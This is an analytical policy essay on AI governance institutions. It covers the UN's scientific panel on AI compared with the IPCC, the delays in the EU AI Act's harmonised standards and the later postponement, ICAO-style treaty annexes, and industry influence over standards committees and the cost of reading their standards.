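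Their appointment was more contentious than the panel's creation. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. The remaining 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. The UN could address the complaint about transparency by publishing the reasons for each choice. The objection to international authority would apply to any panel, although this one has no power over anybody.

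The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It released its first thematic brief, a short paper on a single subject, in September. The next annual report should be ready for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts | The Bureau, which governments elect | The chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
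| Who comments on drafts | Experts and governments | The advisory panel and other senior advisers | The founding resolution leaves the method open |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The panel's members |
| How often | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with short updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs |

Both AI assessments have solved the problem of speed by leaving governments out of the final text, but this has not removed every cause of dilution. Maria Ressa, who chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Bengio, told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Yet the panel warns, in its summary on the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, that by the time the evidence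 is clear it may be too late to act. If the panel leaves out whatever scientists still dispute, it will tend to report dangers at about the point when it may be too late to act on them. Scientific caution of this kind also affected the IPCC's sea-level figures, without any pressure from delegates.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raises other doubts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on how the panel should work, so they passed a vague resolution that leaves out how the panel will get its rules of procedure. They wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. These doubts do not show that the preliminary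 report is wrong, but the panel will need to point to a published procedure that it followed when a government disputes a finding.

### One process or two

In 2024, before the UN had settled its plans, researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University argued that no single body could do the whole job because the aims conflict (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). A body that includes more countries will be slower. Countries that mainly want AI's benefits will lose interest in a report on risks alone, but a report on everything may lack focus. A report that relies on peer-reviewed research will also miss the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves.

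Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two tracks. The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, with governments involved in writing it much as they are at the IPCC. A separate body of independent scientists would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, building on the one Britain had started. The network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host it. The two bodies would share some experts and hold joint events but stay independent, so that delays at the UN could not hold up the yearly report.

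The UN then did nearly the opposite. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some guidance over the panel and more say in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The result is a fast, expert-led UN panel. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might give up the legitimacy that comes from involving governments and still dilute the content on risk. There are now two fast expert reports and no slow one that governments help to write. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. His role in both makes coordination easier, but it also gives a government that distrusts him a reason to dismiss both.

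A government track would give governments a say in the text, but that evidently cannot keep a government that has turned against the subject or the institution. In January 2026 the United States also left the IPCC, where it had the right to approve every line of the summary. A say in the text might do more to keep countries that are interested but suspicious, such as many in the Group of 77. Buck and colleagues point out that part of the IPCC's value lies in the discussions through which scientists and governments reach a common view.

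Speed and government involvement do conflict, as the two-track plan assumes, but the slow track doesn't need to run all the time. Pouget and colleagues themselves concede that a copy of the IPCC may be too ambitious, because later bodies have not gained the same influence and intergovernmental institutions are increasingly deadlocked. Governments could instead approve a short statement of agreed facts only when they are about to negotiate something, such as rules on reporting large training runs. They could draw it from expert reports that are already public and would remain available if governments failed to agree.

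#### Is the science ready?

Huw Roberts's objection, that the IPCC followed almost two decades of joint scientific assessment, is harder to answer with a procedure. In a United Nations University policy brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) describe consensus as the end of a long evaluation in which researchers repeat one another's work and several methods lead to the same answer. They accept that scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what effects it can have.

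Even so, they favour expert panels on AI, with faster reporting and a wider mix of expertise than older panels had. Their most useful precedent is a UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. Experts nominated by 31 member states evaluate the evidence, and agencies such as the IAEA use their evaluations to write safety standards. The committee makes no rules. Velasco and colleagues believe that separating evaluation from rule-making, together with steady funding from the UN's regular budget, has protected the committee's scientific authority for nearly seventy years. They add that the committee can be slow to respond to new issues and depends on others to act on its findings.

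This is a reason for an AI institution to keep the scientific panel outside the body that sets thresholds or makes compliance findings. Developers and governments would press much harder on an assessment that automatically triggered new duties. But the precedent does not fully answer Roberts. Radiation doses can be measured in physical units, but AI researchers still disagree about how to measure the dangers they are assessing, and an honest assessment will have to describe that disagreement until they resolve it.

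Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, suggests that researchers could work towards agreement at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. He distinguishes forming a consensus about evidence from producing it and summarising it. Thousands of papers produce evidence, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best attempt to summarise it, but he sees nobody forming a consensus. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so the conference could put specific claims to a large part of the field, starting with small trials.

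The proposal would give policymakers a way, which they now lack, to tell whether a warning comes from most researchers or from a few well-known ones. A conference is less suited to judging what the answer means, because its participants know machine learning but are not necessarily experts on labour markets, biological weapons or international law. It also depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani thinks it can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules, as it does when it reviews papers. Such rules can remove an individual with a personal stake, but they work less well when much of a field has the same employers. NeurIPS would probably be most useful for surveying researchers on well-defined questions, with the results broken down by employer, so that the UN panel could use them as evidence.

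### Changes that would improve a fast assessment

An expert report can lose governments by failing to answer what they want to know. Letting them approve the questions but not the answers would help, but requiring them all to agree on the questions could cause delays. Governments in the IPCC must also agree on a report's outline. In February 2025 they could not settle the outline of a technical report on removing carbon dioxide, mainly because they disagreed about removing it from bodies of water, and they did not resolve the dispute until October. An AI panel should therefore not require consensus on its questions. Each government could submit a few by a fixed date, and the panel would have to answer those that, say, 20 or more governments supported, even if its answer was that nobody knows. The panel would also need the right to add its own questions, because governments could otherwise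 keep an awkward subject out by never asking about it.

Publishing minority views would correct the opposite fault, a text so cautious that it contains only what everybody accepts. If three or more of the UN panel's 40 members believed the evidence supported a stronger or weaker conclusion, they could publish it beside the main finding with their reasons and names. The panel could then stop requiring broad consensus before it mentions a danger. However, readers could pick whichever opinion suits them, and companies could encourage doubt by quoting a small minority. Saying how many members hold each view would limit this, as would requiring every dissent to answer the main evidence against it.

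Words such as "could" and "may" also make it hard to tell how serious a warning is. The IPCC ties its terms to numbers, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In AI, a single figure can conceal deep disagreement. Suppose that 30 of the 40 members think a certain kind of accident has a 5% chance of happening within two years, and the other 10 put it at 60%. The panel should publish the whole range of estimates, because a minister who saw only the average (about 19%) or the median (5%) wouldn't know that a quarter of the panel thinks the accident more likely than not.

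Probabilities have a further advantage in AI because many forecasts can be checked within a year or two, whereas climate scientists may wait decades to find out whether a projection was right. After a few editions, readers could see whether events the panel called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time. The danger is false precision, because there is no long record of AI accidents from which to calculate a rate. Pouget and colleagues also warn that political interests are especially likely to dilute estimates of this kind, which is a good reason to keep governments away from the figures.

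#### Rapid updates

Short updates would keep an assessment current between annual reports, but the time needed for review limits how quickly they can be published. The IPCC's two rounds of comments normally take at least 16 weeks, which is almost one doubling at the four-month rate. A two-week review by a few specialists would be more likely to miss mistakes like the one about the Himalayan glaciers. The panel could label updates reviewed this way as provisional, then confirm, correct or withdraw each one in the next annual report.

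Faster publication also burdens governments. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. If officials there receive a technical paper every month, they will have little chance to question it, and Kenya's complaint about the IPCC will recur. The panel would do better to publish a few briefs a year and offer governments a session with the experts who wrote each one.

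AI could speed up the reading. Buck and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems continuously scan new research and keep draft chapters up to date, while the authors check the results. They also expect other groups to use the same tools to produce rival versions of a report. A panel on AI would have the added problem of using products made by the companies it was assessing. A search tool that favoured its maker's research, or missed papers in other languages, could bias the report even if nobody intended it. The panel could reduce this risk by running each search with models from several developers and publishing a list of the papers it rejected.

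#### Company data

Even with these changes, scientists would not know what happens inside the companies. The International AI Safety Report relied only on published sources and had no way to use confidential data. Bommasani notes that even basic information, such as what people use the leading models for, remains scarce, although researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to NeurIPS in 2025. Climate science differs because many of its most important measurements are public. This difference will remain as AI research matures, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their data secret.

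An assessment panel needs less access than the evaluators who test models before release. It needs totals and summaries, such as the number and type of serious incidents, the share of use in medicine or programming, and the results of internal safety tests, including the ones a model failed. It doesn't have to run a model or see its weights. Companies could report this information in a common format, and a small group of panel members with no ties to the industry could inspect the underlying records. Outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis, so the panel should state which findings depend on confidential data and never base a major conclusion on one company's figures alone.

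A voluntary scheme would cost little, and the panel could begin by publishing each request and whether the company answered it. But companies would be most willing to send data that made them look good, so the panel might learn more and still get too favourable a picture. Only a legal duty to share data would prevent that, and a UN panel cannot create one. The countries where the developers are based would have to do so, above all the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members.

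## Why technical standards arrive late

Even if the law required companies to share data on AI incidents, they would need a common format for it, and governments usually leave such details to technical standards. ISO and IEC are writing a standard for what an AI incident report should contain. It was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Critics say that standards often arrive too late to be useful. The EU, for example, postponed part of its AI Act when the standards for it were not ready.

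### From proposal to publication

An ISO or IEC standard normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Normal length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National members vote on whether to start, and some promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | Not fixed |
| Committee draft | The committee's members comment | 8 weeks or more |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment on a complete draft | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 weeks |
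| Final vote | National members accept or reject the finished text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text for sale | A few weeks |

The fixed periods before publication add up to at least 48 weeks, even if nobody objects. Drafting and redrafting take longer, and a standard commonly needs about three years in all. For example, ISO registered a draft on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does, on 17 September 2025. The three-month vote could not open until 18 November because of the translation period, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

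CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path. A working group writes a draft, the national members hold a public Enquiry of about 12 weeks, and a Formal Vote follows. The members must then adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. For a harmonised standard, the European Commission also checks the published text against the law. Only then can the standard's reference appear in the Official Journal and give companies the presumption of conformity.

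Objections can send a text back at several of these points. Experts must address the comments from each round, and if their edits change the substance, the committee may need a second Enquiry. A draft that fails a vote returns to the committee. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that the members have already approved. Within a working group, experts can reopen questions. In November 2025 the group on AI risk management was still working through requests to reconsider parts of its draft and had only just settled those about definitions.

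### The timetable of the AI Act standards

The AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. It states these duties in general terms and relies for the technical detail on harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

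| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission makes its request |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| 30 April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission makes a new request, due on 31 August 2025 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | The boards of CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures |
| 22 January 2026 | The Enquiry on quality management closes |
| May 2026 | The drafts on risk management and logging go to Enquiry |
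| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, which postpones the high-risk duties, enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | The quality management standard gains legal effect |

In October 2024, Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing, predicted that the April 2025 deadline for the standards would slip to the end of that year, but the delay was longer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledged "significant delays" but set a new deadline less than ten weeks away. Three weeks after that deadline passed, the committee's secretariat told national officials to expect the first standards in the second half of 2026 (Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025)). At the time, the Act's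 duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026.

The first standard to arrive was EN 18286, on quality management systems, the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, documents and monitors its AI systems. The working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, but the later stages took another year. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

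No harmonised standard for the Act other than EN 18286 seems to have gained legal effect by early December 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's review dated 2 December, described EN 18286 as the first. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July, but some, such as technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, do not help a company show that it complies with the Act.

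CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to Enquiry in May 2026. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did, nearly a year from the start of Enquiry, it will gain legal effect in spring 2027.

### How the delay changed the law

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation entered into force six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

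The delay may have permanent effects. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system on the market before the new date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell hiring software that may never have to comply, although the rule is stricter for systems that public authorities will use.

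The EU could legally have gone ahead without the standards, but complying without them costs companies more. Adam Leon Smith writes in his newsletter that under cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until the relevant standard became available in 2025. Lawmakers had promised companies a simpler route, so postponing was easier than making them pay for such assessments.

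The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. This was a better rule, because many of the experts on the committee work for companies that would have gained time by prolonging the discussion. But the EU has now moved the dates once, so companies may expect it to do so again.

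### Explanations for the delay

The Commission's schedule was unrealistic. It allowed 23 months between the first request and the first deadline, although a standard commonly takes three years. The Commission also requested the standards before the law was final. The EU published the AI Act almost 14 months after the request, which left less than ten months to finish texts that had to match the Act's wording. The schedule explains the missed deadline, but not why only one of the ten subjects had a harmonised standard three and a half years after the request.

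Consensus also takes time. JTC 21 has experts from more than 20 countries, and Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Its secretariat says many of the experts were new to writing standards. Consensus can be slow even when the technology is familiar, and Smith notes that revising a European cement standard has taken more than ten years.

The experts writing AI standards often had no established practice to describe. The Commission asked for standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defines partly as what engineers accept as good practice. Smith points out that no such practice exists for some subjects. A committee can describe how companies usually keep quality records, but there is no usual way to prove that a hiring system's bias is low enough.

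The order in which the drafts progressed suggests that a lack of existing standards causes more delay than the need for consensus. JTC 21 worked on all ten subjects under the same rules. It finished first with quality management, for which companies have had standards for decades. In November 2025, when that draft was already in Enquiry, the groups on bias and dataset quality had not yet produced a working draft. The quality management group may also have had better leaders or less at stake, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

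Existing international standards helped less than they could have. ISO and IEC published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions did not fit the AI Act. ISO's management standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. A company could manage the first kind of risk well by insuring itself against lawsuits. The Commission was right to ask for a new text, but as a result the committee had to renegotiate subjects that international experts had already covered. In July 2026, ISO and IEC were drafting one standard on logging while JTC 21 was drafting another.

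A shortage of staff is the explanation with the least evidence. Skadden and Smith both mention the standards bodies' limited resources, and ETUC reported that an ISO/IEC standard on AI transparency was ready but held up by administrative delays. CEN and CENELEC shortened their processing times and added resources in 2025. More staff would help with editing and translation, but the experts would still have to agree on how much bias is acceptable.

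### The accelerated procedure

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to deliver the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts, already active in the committee, finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The committee could also publish a draft without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote on it was positive. Two weeks earlier, the boards had postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

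Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. Supporters replied that the public Enquiry remained. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the Enquiry is open to anyone in a member country, including people outside national standards organisations. The committee's chair took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

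The critics have a good argument that the accelerated procedure could let a standard be published with real errors that experts had pointed out during the Enquiry. Experts normally use the Enquiry comments to correct a draft before the Formal Vote. Under the accelerated procedure, the committee will address them in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If the Commission cited a standard containing such an error, authorities would presume that a company following the faulty text complied with the law. The Commission's own check might catch the error, but sending the standard back would use up the time the committee had saved.

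The small drafting group is also a concern, because its members choose the wording that everyone else must then argue to change. But dozens of people rarely draft well together, and the ISO stages are already designed for a few experts to write first and the members to comment later. The harm depends on whether the working groups can still change the text. The committee made that harder in November 2025 by introducing a strict time limit on resolving comments.

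EN 18286 does not show whether the critics were right. Its working group had agreed on the draft before the measures took effect, and the committee apparently did not skip the formal approval vote, which CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records as having closed on 11 June 2026. The six delayed drafts will be a better test. One could compare how many substantive Enquiry comments each published text leaves unanswered and how soon the committee has to correct it.

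### Faster ways to write the rules

#### The Code of Practice

The EU first used a code of practice for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which cover frontier models. The Commission's AI Office began drafting in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants and published the final Code in July 2025. The Code was almost ten weeks late, but drafting took only a little over nine months. The Commission approved it less than 13 months after the AI Act's publication, while EN 18286 took 27 months from the same date to gain legal effect.

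Independent experts chaired the drafting groups and decided on the wording after each round of comments, without needing a vote by national delegations. The Code also left difficult questions to the companies. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer defines the levels of risk it considers acceptable and explains how it will stay within them. A standards committee might have spent another year looking for a common level and perhaps failed to find one.

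The Code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't gain the presumption of conformity. A company that refuses, as Meta did, must show compliance in another way. The duties come from the Act and apply whether or not a company signs, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The Code could be useful despite being voluntary because it rested on a binding law. An international agency founded on promises would have no such law behind it.

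#### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if, for example, the standards bodies miss the deadline in its request. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission had grounds to use this power after August 2025, but in November it proposed the postponement instead.

If the Commission had written its own specifications, it would have avoided the national votes, but it would still have lacked established practice to draw on and needed many of the same experts. It would also have been blamed for any mistakes. The power is still useful as a fallback, because a standards committee has less reason to delay if its members know that officials will otherwise write the text without them.

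#### Aviation annexes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, separates the rules that states ratify from those that engineers need to update. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, contains the general duties, and 19 annexes contain the technical standards, on subjects from pilots' licences to airport security. At least two-thirds of the members must ratify a change to the treaty, and the change binds only those that ratify it. ICAO's Council can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the amendment takes effect unless a majority of member states register their disapproval.

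Amendments to ICAO's annexes take about two years on average, because technical panels prepare them and states comment on them. ICAO can act faster in an emergency. Its Council adopted new security standards in December 2001, less than three months after the attacks of 11 September, and they applied from July 2002. The IAEA, by contrast, had to ask each state separately to accept the Additional Protocol.

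States accept ICAO's system partly because they can opt out. A government that cannot or will not follow an aviation standard must notify ICAO of the difference. Other countries may then refuse to recognise certificates that fall below the minimum standard, so its airlines can lose access to foreign airports. An AI agency could not count on similar pressure, because many countries would probably keep using American models even if the United States opted out of a testing rule.

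### What belongs in an AI treaty

The founders of an AI agency could divide its rules by how quickly they go out of date:

| Document | Contents | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Duties to report large training runs, allow tests before release and report serious incidents; inspectors' rights; voting rules | Member states, by ratification | Rarely |
| Annexes | Compute and capability thresholds; the list of incidents to report | The governing board, by two-thirds of votes cast | About once a year |
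| Technical instructions | Test methods, reporting formats and security rules for evaluators | Technical staff, after a short consultation | Every few months |

The treaty itself should not set a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years to go from request to legal effect, and a threshold delayed that long would be badly out of date by the time it applied.

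Governments may refuse to let a board change their obligations so easily. The treaty could reassure them by stating what each threshold is for and limiting how far the board can move it, for example to a factor of ten between reviews. States could opt out of a particular test method if they used an equivalent one. They should not be allowed to opt out of the thresholds, because the countries with the most advanced models would have the strongest reason to do so. The two-thirds vote would then bind countries that voted against a change, and the United States or China might refuse to join on those terms. If they would join only with the right to opt out of thresholds, the treaty should require them to give their reasons publicly and accept a review after a year.

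The treaty should also specify what happens when a technical document is late. Duties should start on a fixed date. If the detailed instructions are not ready by then, an interim version written by the agency's staff should apply until they are, so that nobody would gain time by prolonging the drafting. If a review is late, the existing version should stay in force.

Revising test methods every few months makes it harder for evaluators to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one, because they may have tested the two differently. They could keep a core set of tests unchanged for a year or more and add new ones to it. The test questions should not appear in any public document, because developers might train their models on them, deliberately or not.

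Standards bodies would still be useful to the agency for subjects that change slowly. EN 18286 requires a company to have procedures for testing, documentation and correcting faults but doesn't prescribe a particular test, so it may remain useful for years. The same is probably true of standards on auditors' qualifications, secure record-keeping and the format of incident reports. A three-year process that lets many countries and companies comment does much less harm for these subjects than it would for a capability threshold.

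## Who writes technical standards and who can read them

A procedure that lets many countries and companies comment on a standard is fair only if people outside the industry can also take part and read the finished standard. Critics of AI standards say that a few large companies dominate the committees, which meet in private, and that everyone else has to pay to read the standards. The criticism matters because laws and trade agreements give some of these privately written standards considerable legal weight.

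### How a private document gains public force

EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard for AI, gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the AI Act, as Arthur Cox explains. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has followed the standard, a national authority needs evidence that the company's quality management falls short of Article 17 before it can act on that ground. The company must still show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on biased data and human oversight.

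The benefit is larger for providers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition. They may check their own compliance if they have fully applied harmonised standards, but otherwise they must pay an outside assessor.

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. The case began as a dispute between an Irish building company, James Elliott Construction, and a supplier of crushed rock that had swollen under a building and damaged it. The Irish judges had asked the Court how to interpret the European standard for such rock.

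World trade rules give force to international standards in a different way. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. In 2002 Peru used this rule to challenge an EU law that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, and the WTO's appeal judges ruled for Peru. A voluntary international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a word such as the country of origin.

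A government that wanted stricter AI rules than those in an ISO standard could face a similar challenge. But the agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to AI inside a medical device than to an online chatbot. Under the agreement, a standard also counts as international only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members, so the standards of an AI agency that admitted only like-minded countries would not qualify.

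Governments therefore have a reason to compete over who drafts international standards. In November 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Chinese officials announced that the EU had adopted a China-led international standard on AI data quality. The officials expected the standard to help in judging compliance with European rules. But adoption alone does not give a standard the presumption of conformity, under which products that meet the standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers.

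### Who sits on the EU's AI committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, tried to find out who belongs to JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act standards. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list. The group's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few names from sources such as conference profiles. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, they counted 143 people:

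| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European firms had one person each, while Microsoft and IBM had four.

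The group acknowledges that its sample is partial. It could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the share working for a company or consultancy could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on where the 57 missing people worked. The method may well overcount consultants, because they advertise their expertise on LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants mostly don't. The group, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online.

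The committee's own survey, which began in March 2025, seems to contradict the study. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, because consultants may have called themselves independents in the survey. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample were counted that way, 62% of that sample would come from outside the companies. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who is paying, and consultants on the committee do not have to name their clients publicly. The survey results are on a password-protected platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or how they classified themselves.

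A headcount also doesn't show how much each person does. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. Large companies can afford to supply the people who write. They can also join the national standards body in every country where they have an office, so their employees may speak for several countries at the same meeting. One expert recalled that people from seven countries supported the same view and turned out to "all have the same line manager". That expert was anonymous, but a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described similar behaviour under her own name.

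Defenders of the system reply that national delegations vote, not companies. Each delegation takes its position from a national committee, and the head of the delegation may not depart from it. This limits how much one employee can influence a vote, but the limit is weaker if the same companies are influential in the national committees. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed committee members came from industry, and in Britain only two of 89 came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

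Even so, the large companies have lost at least one important argument. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the AI Act's quality management standard, but the European committee went through it line by line, kept what suited the Act and wrote the rest itself. A representative of Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible.

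The evidence shows that large companies have the most staff in the process, but not that they control the results. A better test of control would be to compare successive drafts and count whose comments changed the text. This is possible for the IPCC, which publishes its drafts and comments, but CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part.

### What it costs to take part

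Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and joining a national delegation requires paying a membership fee to the national standards body. The time required is a bigger burden. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and gathering her members' comments was a full-time job. Someone at another non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the documents. Civil society groups with a seat at CEN and CENELEC have no automatic seat at ISO and IEC, where some of the texts originate, and following the work at both levels would double their workload. A small firm may need the finished standard as much as Microsoft does, but it can't spare an engineer for three years of meetings.

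The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that companies may neglect. According to the European Commission, they receive the following average amounts each year for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

| Organisation | Represents | Annual grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
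| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

None of the four organisations has a vote. The Commission says the grants cover most of their costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be true if the organisations do only as much work as they can afford. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, but ECOS mostly monitors the AI drafts without joining the technical discussions.

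JTC 21 has made more effort to include outsiders than most committees. Since 2023 a task group led by ETUC has worked on inclusiveness and helped issue a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Groups concerned with children's rights, equality and algorithm auditing also take part. Some of these newcomers say they have secured better protection for fundamental rights, which is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the drafts.

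Poorer countries face the same costs with fewer experts and often longer journeys. Many are only correspondent members of ISO, so they can generally observe a committee's work but not vote on its standards. ISO pairs some of their standards bodies with more experienced ones and sponsors some travel. This may get a delegate to meetings, but it does not supply AI engineers at home to study the drafts. The officials quoted by 24 Chasa said that China had published translations of 15 national AI standards, in languages including English and Lao. A regulator in Laos might find a text in its own language more useful than a committee seat it can't afford to fill, but the regulator would have no say in the content.

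### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter to the Commission's president, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Earlier that year the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

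The Commission accepted in its reply of February 2026 that it had a central role. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. But the Commission said it could not interfere in technical content. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

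This is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but the complainant mainly wanted them to disclose it. The Commission replied only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. The Commission could not simply have published the affiliations itself, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

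Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, still had doubts, and in a letter dated 30 April she asked for a meeting about the European Commission's legal power to demand more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to secure greater transparency from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot compel the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her authority. But the Commission could make disclosure a condition of its next request for standards or of its grants to the two bodies. The current request already obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

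### Who can read the result

ISO has charged about 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, which has some 50 pages, and about 130 francs for ISO/IEC 23894, its guidance on managing AI risks. Readers of the guidance also need ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that ISO sells separately. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, is free. National bodies set their own prices for European standards, so the same text can cost several times as much in one country as in another. These prices may deter a job applicant who wants to know what the law requires of hiring software, though a large company will hardly notice them.

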